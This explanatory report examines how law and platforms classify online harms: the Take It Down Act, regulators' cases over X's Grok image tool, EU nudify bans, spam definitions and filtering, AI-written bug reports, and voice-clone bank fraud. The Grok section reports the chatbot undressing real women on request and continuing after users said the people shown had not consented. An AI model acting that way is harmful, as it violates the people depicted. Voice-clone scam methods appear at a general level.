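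| | Copyright notice | X's nudity policy in 2024 | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | The copyright owner | The person shown | The person shown |
| Deadline for removal | Promptly, with no fixed number of hours | None that anyone could enforce | 48 hours |
| What happens if the complaint is false | The poster can send a counter-notice; the claimant risks a perjury charge or damages | X decides | The Act has no counter-notice and no penalty of its own |
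| What a platform risks by doing nothing | A lawsuit by the owner | Very little, because of Section 230 | A civil penalty, if the FTC acts |

Some of the sharpest criticism of the Act came from victims' advocates. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a national helpline for victims of NCII, warned that the Act has no safeguards against false complaints and is "highly susceptible to abuse", according to Harlan, Jo and Crockett in *Mapping the Burden*. Someone could use a false complaint to have a news photograph, a satirical picture or a sex worker's consensual posts removed. The Act also protects platforms that remove material in good faith, so a person whose lawful picture is removed may have no recourse. Qiwei Li shares the worry and expects some "collateral damage" from any law that requires fast removal.

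Defenders of a short deadline can reply that delay does more harm than error, because a platform can restore a lawful picture but can't undo people having seen a fake nude. Research cited by Li and colleagues found that online posts get most of their attention within about 30 hours. A careful week-long inquiry would protect the poster's rights, but by then most of the people who were going to see the picture would have seen it. Harlan and colleagues examined reporting on seven large platforms and criticized most of them for keeping reported images visible when they could have removed them presumptively.

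This is a good argument for removing a picture before investigating, but not for skipping the investigation. Copyright law already has a counter-notice and a penalty for knowingly false complaints, so Congress could add both here without extending the 48-hour deadline. The penalty might not deter many people, given how easily X accepted false claims from fictitious women.

The Act has other gaps. It doesn't cover sites that mainly publish material they select themselves. It criminalizes publishing a fake but not creating one. Harlan and colleagues also find it unclear what the Act requires of AI companies whose tools produce these images but who don't host users' posts. And platforms don't have to publish how many removal requests they get, so researchers will struggle to measure the problem or the Act's effect on it.

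A victim still has to find the pictures, document them, report them and start again when they reappear on another site. The seven platforms define and categorize non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) differently, so she may have to learn a new set of reporting menus each time. Sometimes a platform only hides the picture from the person who reported it.

So far, the FTC has mostly issued warnings. It wrote to a dozen websites in May 2026, when the duty took effect. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked victims to report platforms that had missed the deadline. The agency apparently hadn't sued any platform under the Act by early December. Federal prosecutors have enforced the criminal provisions more actively. In July, Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) described a "flurry of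 prosecutions" and a report that raised serious questions about the cases.

If copyright notices worked because of legal pressure, the effect of the 48-hour removal deadline will depend heavily on the FTC's enforcement record. Any copyright owner can sue a website that ignores a notice, but a victim can't sue a platform for missing the deadline, because Congress left enforcement of the removal duty to the FTC. Platforms may still comply to avoid becoming the agency's first case. But the new category could end up like Title IX in schools, where the duty is clear but rarely enforced.

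### The Grok images under six categories

In late 2025 X added image editing by Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to its main interface. Users could ask Grok to alter a photograph of a real person, and many asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis. This took no skill, and Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that people used ordinary photographs posted online.

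The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images of adults and children within days, a figure Harlan and colleagues repeat. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) cites the same group's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Another group, AI Forensics, studied images from posts mentioning Grok over eight days. Computer Weekly reported its findings that 53% showed people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of these people presented as women.

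"Sexualised" and "minimal attire" are researchers' categories and are wider than some of the legal ones. The Take It Down Act covers only pictures that show nudity or sexual conduct, so it doesn't cover a picture in which Grok has put a woman in a bikini. The Act's removal duty was also still months from taking effect. English law is broader and also covers many pictures of people in underwear. Authorities therefore disagreed about how many of these images were illegal, as well as about who was responsible.

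| Who classified it | What they called it | What power that gave | Where it stood by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Misconduct by users who typed illegal prompts | Removing posts and suspending accounts | X had also restricted Grok |
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Possible intimate image abuse, pornography and CSAM on a regulated service | Fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Investigation in its decision phase; X had changed its age checks |
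| European Commission | A systemic risk that a very large platform must assess and reduce | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Investigation undecided |
| Data protection authorities in the UK and Ireland | Possible unlawful use of personal data | Fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, and orders to stop | Both had opened investigations in February |
| California's attorney general | Possible violations of state law on sexual deepfakes and CSAM | Court orders and civil penalties | He had demanded in January that xAI stop |
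| Private plaintiffs | Harm from a product without standard safeguards | Damages and court orders | Allegations still unproven |

X blamed its users. In early January its safety account warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as people who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Users did share the blame, and someone who asks a chatbot to undress a neighbor is an obvious person to prosecute. But calling the problem user misconduct leaves out xAI's decisions about which requests Grok would refuse. Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said the people pictured hadn't consented.

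X's enforcement against users was also patchy. Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a German research and campaign group, reported an X post that advertised nudify tools by asking whether readers had ever wanted to see a neighbor without clothes. X replied that the post broke no rule, Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X*. AlgorithmWatch had earlier asked X for data to study such tools, using a right that EU law gives researchers who investigate "systemic risks". X refused, saying the group hadn't shown that its research concerned those risks. X had given other researchers the same answer, word for word.

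On January 12, Ofcom (2026) began investigating whether X had properly assessed and managed the risk of illegal content under the Online Safety Act 2023, not whether a particular woman's picture should come down. The Act applies because Grok's pictures appeared on a social network. Katten, a law firm, explains that AI images users share with each other count as user-generated content, just as photographs do. The Act doesn't cover a chatbot if people can talk only to the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography.

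Ofcom must give a company a provisional decision and time to respond before making a final one. In October 2026, after nine months, its investigation of X entered the stage where Ofcom decides whether X broke the law. By then Ofcom had found that some users could see pornography on X without verifying their age. X changed its systems, so Ofcom narrowed the rest of the case to illegal content and complaint handling, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open.

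The European Commission is applying the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Suzanne Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. In one of them, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a closely related system, and that platforms shouldn't be able to choose which of their features to assess. X may have assumed that the chatbot was a separate service. As of December 3, 2026, Vergnolle was still waiting for the Commission's decision. She thinks that failing to get results against such clearly illegal content would be a bad sign for disputes over disinformation or addictive design.

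The data protection category has a modest place in the public debate, but it covers pictures that the sexual categories leave out. A photograph of an identifiable person is generally personal data whether she is naked or dressed. The authorities therefore have to decide whether xAI and X had a lawful basis for processing her photograph in this way, without having to settle whether a bikini picture is "intimate". A victim may still feel that "unlawful processing" doesn't capture what was done to her.

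Private plaintiffs have focused on how xAI built its product. According to Vergnolle, they claim that the company left out "industry-standard guardrails". She also mentions an accusation that xAI trained its model on CSAM. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, which would make investors potential victims too.

None of the investigations by Ofcom or the Commission had led to a fine over Grok by early December 2026. X changed Grok and its age checks before any ruling, so the threat of a ruling may have had some effect, though bad publicity could equally explain the changes to Grok. Cases about a company's systems are slow because investigators have to establish how the whole service works, but these cases can protect far more people than a notice about one picture. Neither Ofcom nor the Commission can award compensation to the woman in the picture,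 however.

### Bans on nudify tools

Because a removal request comes after somebody has made and posted a picture, legislators have begun to regulate the tools. The European Union has added nudify tools to the practices that its AI Act prohibits, and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect on December 2, 2026. According to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*, the ban was part of the AI Act Omnibus, a package of amendments that Irish MEP Michael McNamara steered through as rapporteur.

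The AI Act ban quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or showing that person in "sexually explicit activities", without explicit consent. A second provision covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

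Almost any capable image generator could produce such a picture if its developer did nothing to prevent it. Under the ban, providers can't put a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical protection, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). A general chatbot like Grok could therefore violate the ban even if nobody marketed it for undressing people. The ban's reach will depend largely on what counts as "adequate" and on whether "intimate parts" includes a body in a transparent bikini. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027.

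*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudify websites were still available in the EU just after the ban began. A day or so is too soon to judge a law, but these sites show how hard enforcement will be. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new prohibitions when it hasn't vigorously enforced the ones it has. That complaint is fair for Grok, which runs on a platform the Commission could already regulate. It is less persuasive for small nudify sites, because the Digital Services Act applies its strongest duties only to the largest platforms.

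*Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), gives some idea of how much happens on smaller sites. It reports a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The search found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. "Associated with" is a broad category. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. For 22, a page with their biography or official portrait linked directly to a nudify tool. Many of the other findings were traces in search results, some of which may never have led to a picture.

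Shultz and colleagues also point out that EU law still has no fixed deadline for removing such images, while the United States and the UK now require removal within 48 hours. In September, Ofcom (2026) told companies they had only weeks left to put measures against illegal intimate images in place. The EU now bans the tools used to make these images, but the United States has no federal ban on them.

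Some American states have tried to ban the tools themselves. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and in July 2026 xAI, the company that makes Grok, sued to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), who writes the technology policy blog Techdirt, thinks nudification apps deserve contempt but Minnesota drafted its law far too broadly. The lawsuit turns a dispute about sexual abuse into one about speech, with xAI as the party claiming an injury.

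Other proposals concern the businesses that nudify tools rely on. Apple and Google forbid nudify apps in their stores, but the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found many by searching there in 2026. Harlan and colleagues report that those apps had been downloaded 483 million times and had earned more than $122 million. Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to have a duty to check whom they serve. These companies are easier to find than the anonymous owner of an offshore website, and people have much less reason to run a nudify service that can't take payments.

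## Spam as commerce, trespass or speech

A fake nude can do lasting harm to one identifiable person, while a spam message usually wastes a few seconds of its reader's time. Spam is a serious problem only because a sender can put out millions of messages for almost nothing. This makes it hard to say who the victim is or what the wrong is. Americans have treated spam as bad manners, interference with somebody else's computer, a kind of advertising, and speech. Email providers have blocked most of it without settling which of these it is.

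### Commercial email or bulk email

Sorkin (2003), in *Spam Legislation in the United States*, gives two traditional definitions of spam: unsolicited commercial email and unsolicited bulk email. The commercial definition depends on the content of the message, while the bulk definition depends on whether the recipient agreed to get it and how many other people got the same thing. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of spam sources for mail systems, insists on the bulk definition and holds that spam is an issue about "consent, not content".

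If a charity buys a list of 200,000 email addresses and sends them all an appeal for flood victims, the appeal is spam under the bulk definition because nobody on the list agreed to receive it. It isn't spam under the commercial definition, because the charity isn't selling anything. If a salesman finds one factory manager's address and writes unprompted to offer her conveyor belts, his message is spam under the commercial definition but not under the bulk definition, since Spamhaus regards a lone sales enquiry as normal email.

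The commercial definition is easier to apply than the bulk one. Someone who gets a single message often can't tell whether the sender wrote to anyone else, as the Internet Society's *What Is Spam* (2014) points out, but she can see that it is an advertisement. The Internet Society also thinks the definitions cover roughly the same messages in practice. This is probably true of most junk mail, which is both commercial and bulk, but the legal disputes have mostly been about mail that is only one of the two.

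Large mailbox providers use a third definition of spam, "mail our users complain about", according to *Define "spam"* (2010), a post by the email consultancy Word to the Wise. This definition spares them from arguing with senders about who gave permission.

| Message | Unsolicited commercial email? | Unsolicited bulk email? | Mail that users complain about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charity's appeal to 200,000 strangers | No | Yes | Yes, if enough of them report it |
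| One sales message to one stranger | Yes | No | Hardly, since a single complaint barely registers |
| A shop's newsletter that readers signed up for and now dislike | No | No | Yes, if enough of them report it |

Marketers had a financial interest in how spam was defined. In May 2003, while Congress was considering a law on spam, Spamhaus' *The Spam Definition and Legalization Game* (2003) accused the Direct Marketing Association, the advertisers' trade group, of redefining spam as pornography and scams sent fraudulently. Sorkin, a law professor with less at stake, also noted that some marketers wanted the word to cover only fraudulent email, which would have excluded their own mailings. This was the reverse of the process Best described, in which campaigners widen a category to bring in a new problem.

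### From bad manners to trespass

At first, the only rules against spam were customs. In 1994 two immigration lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their services for the US green card lottery on more than 5,500 message boards of Usenet, an early discussion network. Few of the boards had anything to do with immigration. Users were furious, but no one could point to a law the pair had broken. The two then published a book arguing that the users' codes of behavior had no legal force and that businesses could ignore them, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* recounts.

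The essay also describes how early network users punished norm-breakers with pranks, verbal abuse, counter-hacking, death threats and, in one case, the exposure of explicit photographs. Community enforcement could evidently be much worse than the offence. It also depended on shame, which doesn't work on a stranger who has come to make money.

Internet providers turned to property law. CompuServe sued Cyber Promotions, a bulk advertiser, for trespass to chattels, an old civil wrong of interfering with someone's movable property. In 1997 a federal court in Ohio accepted the theory. CompuServe had presented evidence that mass mailings, especially from forged addresses, used up disk space and processing power that its subscribers needed. Hotmail and America Online soon won similar cases.

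Trespass let providers get court orders, but only for harm to the machines. A landowner can sue someone who walks across the land without damaging it, but the owner of a movable object, such as a computer, generally has to show that the interference damaged it, deprived the owner of its use or hurt some other protected interest.

Kourosh Hamidi's case tested that limit. Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails over 21 months criticizing how the company treated its staff. Each went to thousands of employees, perhaps as many as 35,000. He broke no security barriers and took anyone who asked off his mailing list. He sent another mailing after Intel told him to stop, and he switched computers when it tried to block his messages. Intel sued for trespass and won in the lower courts.

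In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), four of the seven justices on the Supreme Court of California ruled for Hamidi because his emails had not slowed or damaged Intel's computers. Intel had lost working time while employees read and discussed the emails, but the majority did not regard that as an injury to the computers, any more than an unpleasant letter injures a mailbox. It added that providers could still sue spammers whose volume of email impaired their systems.

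Hamidi was a spammer by Spamhaus's definition, since he wrote to thousands of people who hadn't asked to hear from him, but not by the commercial definition. The court avoided choosing between the definitions by considering only the load on the machines. This approach protected a critic of a powerful company, but under it the employees who found his emails a nuisance had no claim, because they didn't own the computers. And as storage and processing became cheaper, providers must have found it harder to prove that any one sender had burdened them.

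### What Congress chose

By 2003, 36 states had laws against spam. Most targeted deception, such as forged addresses and misleading subject lines, and let senders keep emailing people until told to stop. California and Delaware prohibited most unsolicited commercial email outright. Congress had a precedent for such a ban. In 1991 it had prohibited unsolicited fax advertisements, partly because they shifted the advertiser's costs onto the recipient.

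The CAN-SPAM Act of December 2003 took the milder approach. It applies to commercial email, even a single message, but excludes messages such as receipts to existing customers. Senders must not falsify routing information or use deceptive subject lines. They must give a physical address and a way to opt out, and must stop emailing anyone who opts out. The salesman in the example must therefore follow the Act, while the charity does not have to. European rules from 2002 generally require the recipient's consent before the first marketing message, whereas an American company may send one to anybody.

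The Act also displaced state laws that specifically regulate commercial email, except where they prohibit falsity or deception, so California's ban never took effect. The Act's supporters said that businesses couldn't cope with a patchwork of state rules. They had a point, since a sender usually can't tell which state an address belongs to, but a national rule requiring consent would have been just as uniform. The *Issues in Science and Technology* essay finds the same complaint in current calls to override state AI laws, and argues that technology companies tend to make it when state rules become costly for them.

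Congress also limited who could sue. The FTC, some other federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet access providers can bring cases under the Act. Individual recipients can't, and neither can ordinary businesses whose employees get spam. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that James Gordon, who ran a small email service largely to collect spam and sue over it, couldn't sue under the Act because he hadn't suffered the kind of harm it requires of a provider. By contrast, 26 states had let recipients sue. Sorkin guessed that people had brought thousands of such cases, many of them in small claims courts. He also reported wide agreement that the state laws had failed to reduce spam, so it's hard to say how much protection people lost.

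Spammers also mostly ignored the new law. MX Logic, an email security company, found that 97% of spam in 2004 violated it. Spamhaus had predicted that Congress would legalize honest bulk advertising, that millions of small businesses would start spamming, and that email would melt down within 18 months and force Congress to pass a real ban. Congress did roughly what Spamhaus expected, but email did not melt down and Congress did not pass the ban.

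A Virginia case shows why legislators might prefer the commercial definition even though engineers don't. Three times in July 2003, Jeremy Jaynes sent more than 10,000 advertisements to America Online subscribers within 24 hours, using false routing information to hide their origin. Virginia law made this a felony for any unsolicited bulk email, commercial or not, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

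In *Jaynes v. Commonwealth* (2008), the Virginia Supreme Court struck down the statute and threw out Jaynes's convictions. Anyone who wants to send email anonymously has to falsify its routing information, so the state had in effect banned anonymous bulk email, including political and religious messages. The court observed that publishing the Federalist Papers by email under a pseudonym would have broken the law. Jaynes's own emails were commercial, but Virginia couldn't use the statute against him either because it was overbroad, like Albany County's ban on cyberbullying. A legislature that adopts Spamhaus's definition faces the same problem, because bulk email includes a great deal of speech that the government may not punish.

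### Filtering without a definition

Filters are the main reason email remained usable. A receiving mail system typically checks the sender's address and domain against blocklists, tests whether the message came from the domain it names, and compares the message with earlier spam. It then delivers the message, moves it to a spam folder, or rejects it.

The comparison can use simple probability, a method the programmer Paul Graham popularized in 2002. Suppose half of all incoming mail is spam, so the odds of spam start at 1 to 1. If a message contains a word that is 20 times as common in spam as in wanted mail, the odds rise to 20 to 1, or about 95%. If it also contains a word that is five times as common in wanted mail, such as the name of the reader's street, the odds fall to 4 to 1, or 80%. This treats the words as independent, which they aren't quite, but it works well enough to be useful.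 The frequencies come from messages that people have already sorted.

The filter relies on users' past decisions instead of a definition of spam, and it can be wrong about a message without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. A provider can apply the same filter to mail from any country without proving harm to its servers, identifying the sender, or separating advertising from politics. The Internet Society notes that providers generally treat political and religious spam like any other kind, even though the law is more lenient towards it.

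Filtering has hidden spam from readers without stopping people from sending it. Issues in Science and Technology cites an estimate of 160 billion spam emails a day, nearly half of all email. Google has said that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Google's figure for its own filter needs some caution, especially because it depends on what Google counts as spam, but people clearly send far more spam than readers see.

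Other private companies have sometimes reduced the sending of spam too. In November 2008, without a court order, two internet carriers cut off McColo, a California hosting company whose servers controlled large networks of hijacked computers. Worldwide spam fell by more than half but recovered within months.

Filtering is fast and cheap, but it compensates nobody and leaves the sender unpunished. It also makes errors that are hard to notice. A woman whose job offer went to the spam folder may never know, and the employer may think she ignored it. With filtering, a few companies decide which messages get through by guessing what recipients want, rather than by applying rules about what people may send.

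### Political mail in the spam folder

American campaigns raise much of their money by email, so they can lose donations when a filter marks their messages as spam. Researchers at North Carolina State University found that Gmail had marked about 68% of Republican campaign emails as spam, against 8% of Democratic ones, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*. The same research found that other email services had marked more Democratic mail as spam. The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in 2022, alleging that Gmail was suppressing its messages because of their politics, which Google denied.

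The RNC tried several categories, including common carriage. It argued that Google was a common carrier, like a telephone company, which must carry messages without discrimination. At the appeal hearing, its lawyer accepted that a carrier may block harmful material. Judge Michelle Friedland replied that spam is "kind of in the eye of the beholder", Courthouse News reported.

In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Google in *Republican National Committee v. Google*. The judges doubted that common-carrier rules apply to email. Even if the rules did apply, they reasoned, Google provides filtering as a service to Gmail's users, and the RNC wasn't one. They also worried that holding Google responsible to senders would discourage useful filtering. The decision isn't binding precedent, and because it depended on the RNC's relationship with Google, it didn't settle whether the filter was biased.

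By then the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had put the complaint in another category. In August 2025 its chairman sent the head of Google's parent company, Alphabet, a letter titled *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025). It warned that filtering Republican mail while delivering similar Democratic mail could be an unfair or deceptive practice. This treated Gmail users who weren't getting messages they expected as the victims, which avoids the problem that defeated the RNC's lawsuit. Ferguson relied on press reports and complaints and offered no test of the filter. The FTC is also the main enforcer of CAN-SPAM, which doesn't cover political appeals.

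People who track spam had a different explanation. They run spamtraps, which are unused email addresses that nobody has signed up for mail. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, reported that one company's traps received far more emails from WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, than from ActBlue, the Democratic one. The head of SURBL, a blocklist, said his traps showed the same pattern. He blamed bought or harvested mailing lists and said he didn't care about the emails' content.

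Two economists later estimated that WinRed lost 142,126 first-time donations in two periods of 2025 when filters were catching its mail, according to *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026). From February through April, the problem affected only Outlook, where first-time donations were 83% below normal. Between June 30 and September 15, they were 75% below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and that period ended when Google stopped using a popular blocklist. If the estimate is roughly right, it supports the Republicans on one point, that many people never saw appeals they would have answered. But a drop at three competing companies looks more like the effect of a shared blocklist than of political bias at Google. WinRed's clients could have been mailing bad lists and also losing willing donors, since a blocklist that marks down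 a domain affects everyone the domain writes to.

Google then gave political senders their own category, as it had in a pilot program that ended in January 2023. Since September 8, 2026, candidates, parties and political committees have been able to register as verified Gmail senders. They must pass identity checks and keep their user-reported spam rate below 0.3%, averaged over 14 days. *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026) quotes a Republican fundraiser who called the change "long overdue".

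"Bypass" may be too strong. *Verified, not invited*, a post by the email delivery company Mailgun, points out that Google hasn't explained what happens to a verified message that the filter would otherwise have caught. But Google puts senders who break the rules back under standard filtering, so verified senders must get some special treatment. It also warns campaigns that their definition of "unsolicited" may differ from their recipients'. Charities don't qualify, according to NGP VAN's *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, so a candidate who emails 200,000 people about a flood can get treatment that a charity raising money for the victims can't. Google has chosen to treat political senders differently, though a filter doesn't need to distinguish between kinds of sender.

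### Mass text written by AI

Spam appears wherever people can send many messages without paying for each one, and the Internet Society traces the pattern to a flat-rate telegraph service in the 1800s. Email made sending nearly free, but somebody still had to write the message. Generative AI has removed most of the work of writing, and people call the results spam too.

Google did so for web pages. In March 2024 it replaced a search rule about automatically generated text with one against "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings instead of helping users. The new rule applies whether a person or an AI model wrote the pages. Google can rank them lower or drop the site from its results.

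The definition of email spam as bulk mail sent without the recipient's consent doesn't fit AI-generated web pages well, because nobody sends them to anyone. Google instead used the publisher's purpose to define spam. This avoids punishing a shop for using AI to describe 10,000 products accurately, but purpose is harder to judge than volume, and publishers who lose traffic have to persuade Google that they meant to be useful.

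Open-source software projects, which publish their code for anyone to use and often rely on volunteers, have a harder problem. Curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, used to pay people who found security flaws in it. People began submitting AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop" and that only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Three or four people had to deal with each report, sometimes for hours. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

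Maintainers call this spam, but it meets neither half of Spamhaus's definition. The reports weren't unsolicited, because curl had invited them. They weren't bulk either, because most came one at a time from different people, and curl got only about two a week. The *Issues in Science and Technology* essay summarizes two features that the historian Finn Brunton finds in spam, and these fit better. Spammers use a channel for something other than its users' purpose, and they strain its capacity. At curl, the capacity was the attention of a few experts, and a handful of plausible reports could exhaust it.

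A limit on volume could have excluded a very useful contributor. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible flaws that he had found with AI tools, and the project fixed about 50 bugs as a result. He was the nearest thing to a bulk sender. Ending the rewards was a more sensible response, because it removed the incentive to submit a worthless report in the hope of payment but still let people like him contribute.

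AI also weakens the volume test for email itself. Spamhaus defines bulk messages as having "substantively identical content". A company can now have a model write 200,000 sales pitches, each mentioning the recipient's job and latest project, so no two are alike. Spamhaus could reply that the offer is still the same. A filter that compares wording would have more trouble matching the messages, though a provider can still count how much mail comes from one domain. Gmail, for example, has additional requirements for anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day, and Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* announced stricter enforcement from November 2025. A sender can try to stay below such a threshold by spreading the mail over many domains.

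Volume remains a good test when each message is nearly harmless and the total is the problem, as with junk pages or floods of automated comments. A provider can apply it without deciding whether the text is true or whether a machine wrote it. But Matwyshyn (2006) argued that spam had already become mainly a vehicle for crime, and the number of messages is a poor measure of the damage a crime does. A volume test would miss a swindler who clones a son's voice and makes a single call to the mother.

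## Fraud by cloned voice and who bears the loss

A swindler who calls a mother in her son's voice and asks for bail money is committing fraud. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a decision by the US telephone regulator about another cloned voice, lists the five elements American courts usually require for civil fraud: a statement is false, it concerns a fact that matters, the speaker knows it is false, the speaker intends to deceive, and the victim acts in reliance on it. To recover damages, the victim must also have lost something through that reliance. In the bail call, the false statement is that the son is speaking, the mother relies on it when she pays, and the money is her loss.

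Calling a cloned-voice scam fraud gives the victim several places to turn. The police can investigate, a consumer agency can take the complaint and look for a pattern, and the victim's bank can try to stop the payment. Sometimes the bank has to refund the victim.

The fraud category misses harms that don't involve a loss of this kind. If the mother panics for ten minutes and then hangs up, she has no loss to claim, although prosecutors could charge the caller with attempted fraud. If somebody clones a teacher's voice to make him seem to say something racist, the recording deceives listeners and humiliates him. But he didn't rely on the deception and nobody paid, so he would have to use defamation or harassment law. Even in the bail call, fraud law treats the mother as the victim, not the son whose voice the swindler copied.

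### Who sent the money

Suppose Ruth, an American bank customer, has $8,000 in her checking account. If a fraudster takes it, whether she gets it back depends mostly on whether the transfer counts as unauthorized. Under the federal rules on electronic payments, a transfer is unauthorized if someone else initiated it without her authority and she got no benefit from it.

In the first version, a thief uses a clone of Ruth's voice to pass her bank's voice check. He resets her password and sends himself the $8,000 through the bank's app. This transfer is unauthorized, so the bank generally has to refund it. According to the US consumer finance agency's guidance, the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, the bank must investigate promptly and correct the error within one business day of confirming it. The bank can't increase Ruth's share of the loss for carelessness, though she may bear some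 of the loss if she reports it late.

In the second version, the thief calls Ruth in her grandson's voice, and she opens the app and sends the $8,000 herself. She initiated the transfer, so it is authorized, and the bank generally owes her nothing.

In a third version, the caller persuades Ruth to read out a code that her bank has just texted her, and he uses it to make the transfer. The CFPB treats this transfer as unauthorized, even though Ruth gave him the code. She was deceived in both the second and third versions, but she gets a refund only if the thief makes the transfer himself.

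Banks have a reasonable argument for the distinction. A bank can check whether Ruth is the person giving an instruction, but it can't easily tell whether the person she is paying is her grandson, whereas Ruth can call him back. If banks had to refund every payment a customer regretted, some customers would take less care and others would lie. But this argument assumes that customers can protect themselves, and recognizing a relative's voice used to be a fairly good way to do so. *When Your Clone Calls* (Šlerka, 2026) recounts the case of Sharon Brightwell, an American who answered her phone in July 2025, saw her daughter's number on the screen and heard what sounded like her daughter's voice. Banks also have information customers lack, such as whether the receiving account is new or has already drawn complaints.

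The first version of Ruth's case also has an exception, because the federal refund rule may not apply if the thief uses the cloned voice to fool a bank employee. The rule doesn't cover a one-off transfer that a caller asks an employee to make, as BankersOnline's *Reg. E Applicability Confusion* (2004) explains. It also excludes wire transfers. State commercial law may still require a refund, but the customer can bear the loss if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure.

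A right to a refund for unauthorized payments helps only customers who notice the payments on their bank statements, and some victims never do. National Trading Standards' *Phone scams take sinister twist as victims’ voices cloned* reports that British criminals have called older people with a fake "lifestyle survey", cloned their voices and used the clones to fake their consent to direct debits. Many of the victims don't realize they are being defrauded, according to The Independent's *Urgent warning over AI phone scam targeting older victims*.

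Other cases are hard to classify. *US Banks Sued After Artificial Intelligence Sparks $20,000 Fraudulent Transfer* (Emem, 2025) reports that criminals hacked the email of Gary Cunningham, a Texan, and used a clone of his voice to persuade his accountant to send $20,000 to an unfamiliar account. Cunningham sued two banks, including the one that held the receiving account. The clone had fooled his accountant, but not him or, apparently, his own bank. If the accountant had authority to make payments for him, the banks can argue that the transfer was authorized.

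ABA Banking Journal (2026) describes how banks are exploring software that checks calls for signs of a generated voice. This could protect a bank's own phone lines, but it can't protect Ruth, because the bank isn't on the line when the thief calls her. To stop her payment, the bank would have to notice something odd about the payment itself, and American rules give it less reason to try.

### Britain's refund rule

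Britain calls these payments authorized push payment (APP) scams, and since October 2024 it has required banks and other payment firms to refund most of them. The customer's bank and the bank that received the money each bear half the cost. The maximum refund is £85,000 per claim, and the bank can deduct up to £100 unless the customer is vulnerable.

| How the thief uses the cloned voice | United States | Britain |
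|---|---|---|
| Passes the bank's voice check, then sends the money through the app | Generally a refund | Generally a refund |
| Gets a login code from the customer, then sends the money | Generally a refund | Generally a refund, unless the customer was grossly negligent |
| Persuades the customer to send a domestic bank transfer | Generally no refund | A refund of up to £85,000, less up to £100 |
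| Persuades the customer to pay with cryptocurrency | Generally no refund | Outside the 2024 rule |

The rule doesn't cover card payments or international transfers either, and a bank can reject a claim from a customer who was complicit or particularly careless, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. These exclusions matter more than the cap, which the regulator lowered from a planned £415,000 after banks objected. The lower cap seems to have cost victims little, since more than 99% of reimbursable claims are below it.

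Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, compared the rule's first year with 2023. The value of APP scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%, but total refunds stayed about the same because losses were smaller. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, so the benefits exceeded the costs by £17 million to £29 million.

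These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the rule caused the fall. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Fraud fell most at the firms that had had the highest rates, which Frontier Economics took as evidence that the rule was partly responsible, but firms tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway. Many victims of long investment scams had not yet discovered them when the evaluators collected the data, and some criminals may have switched to payments that the rule doesn't cover. On the other hand, fraud might have grown without the rule as criminals adopted AI, in which case the comparison with 2023 understates the benefit.

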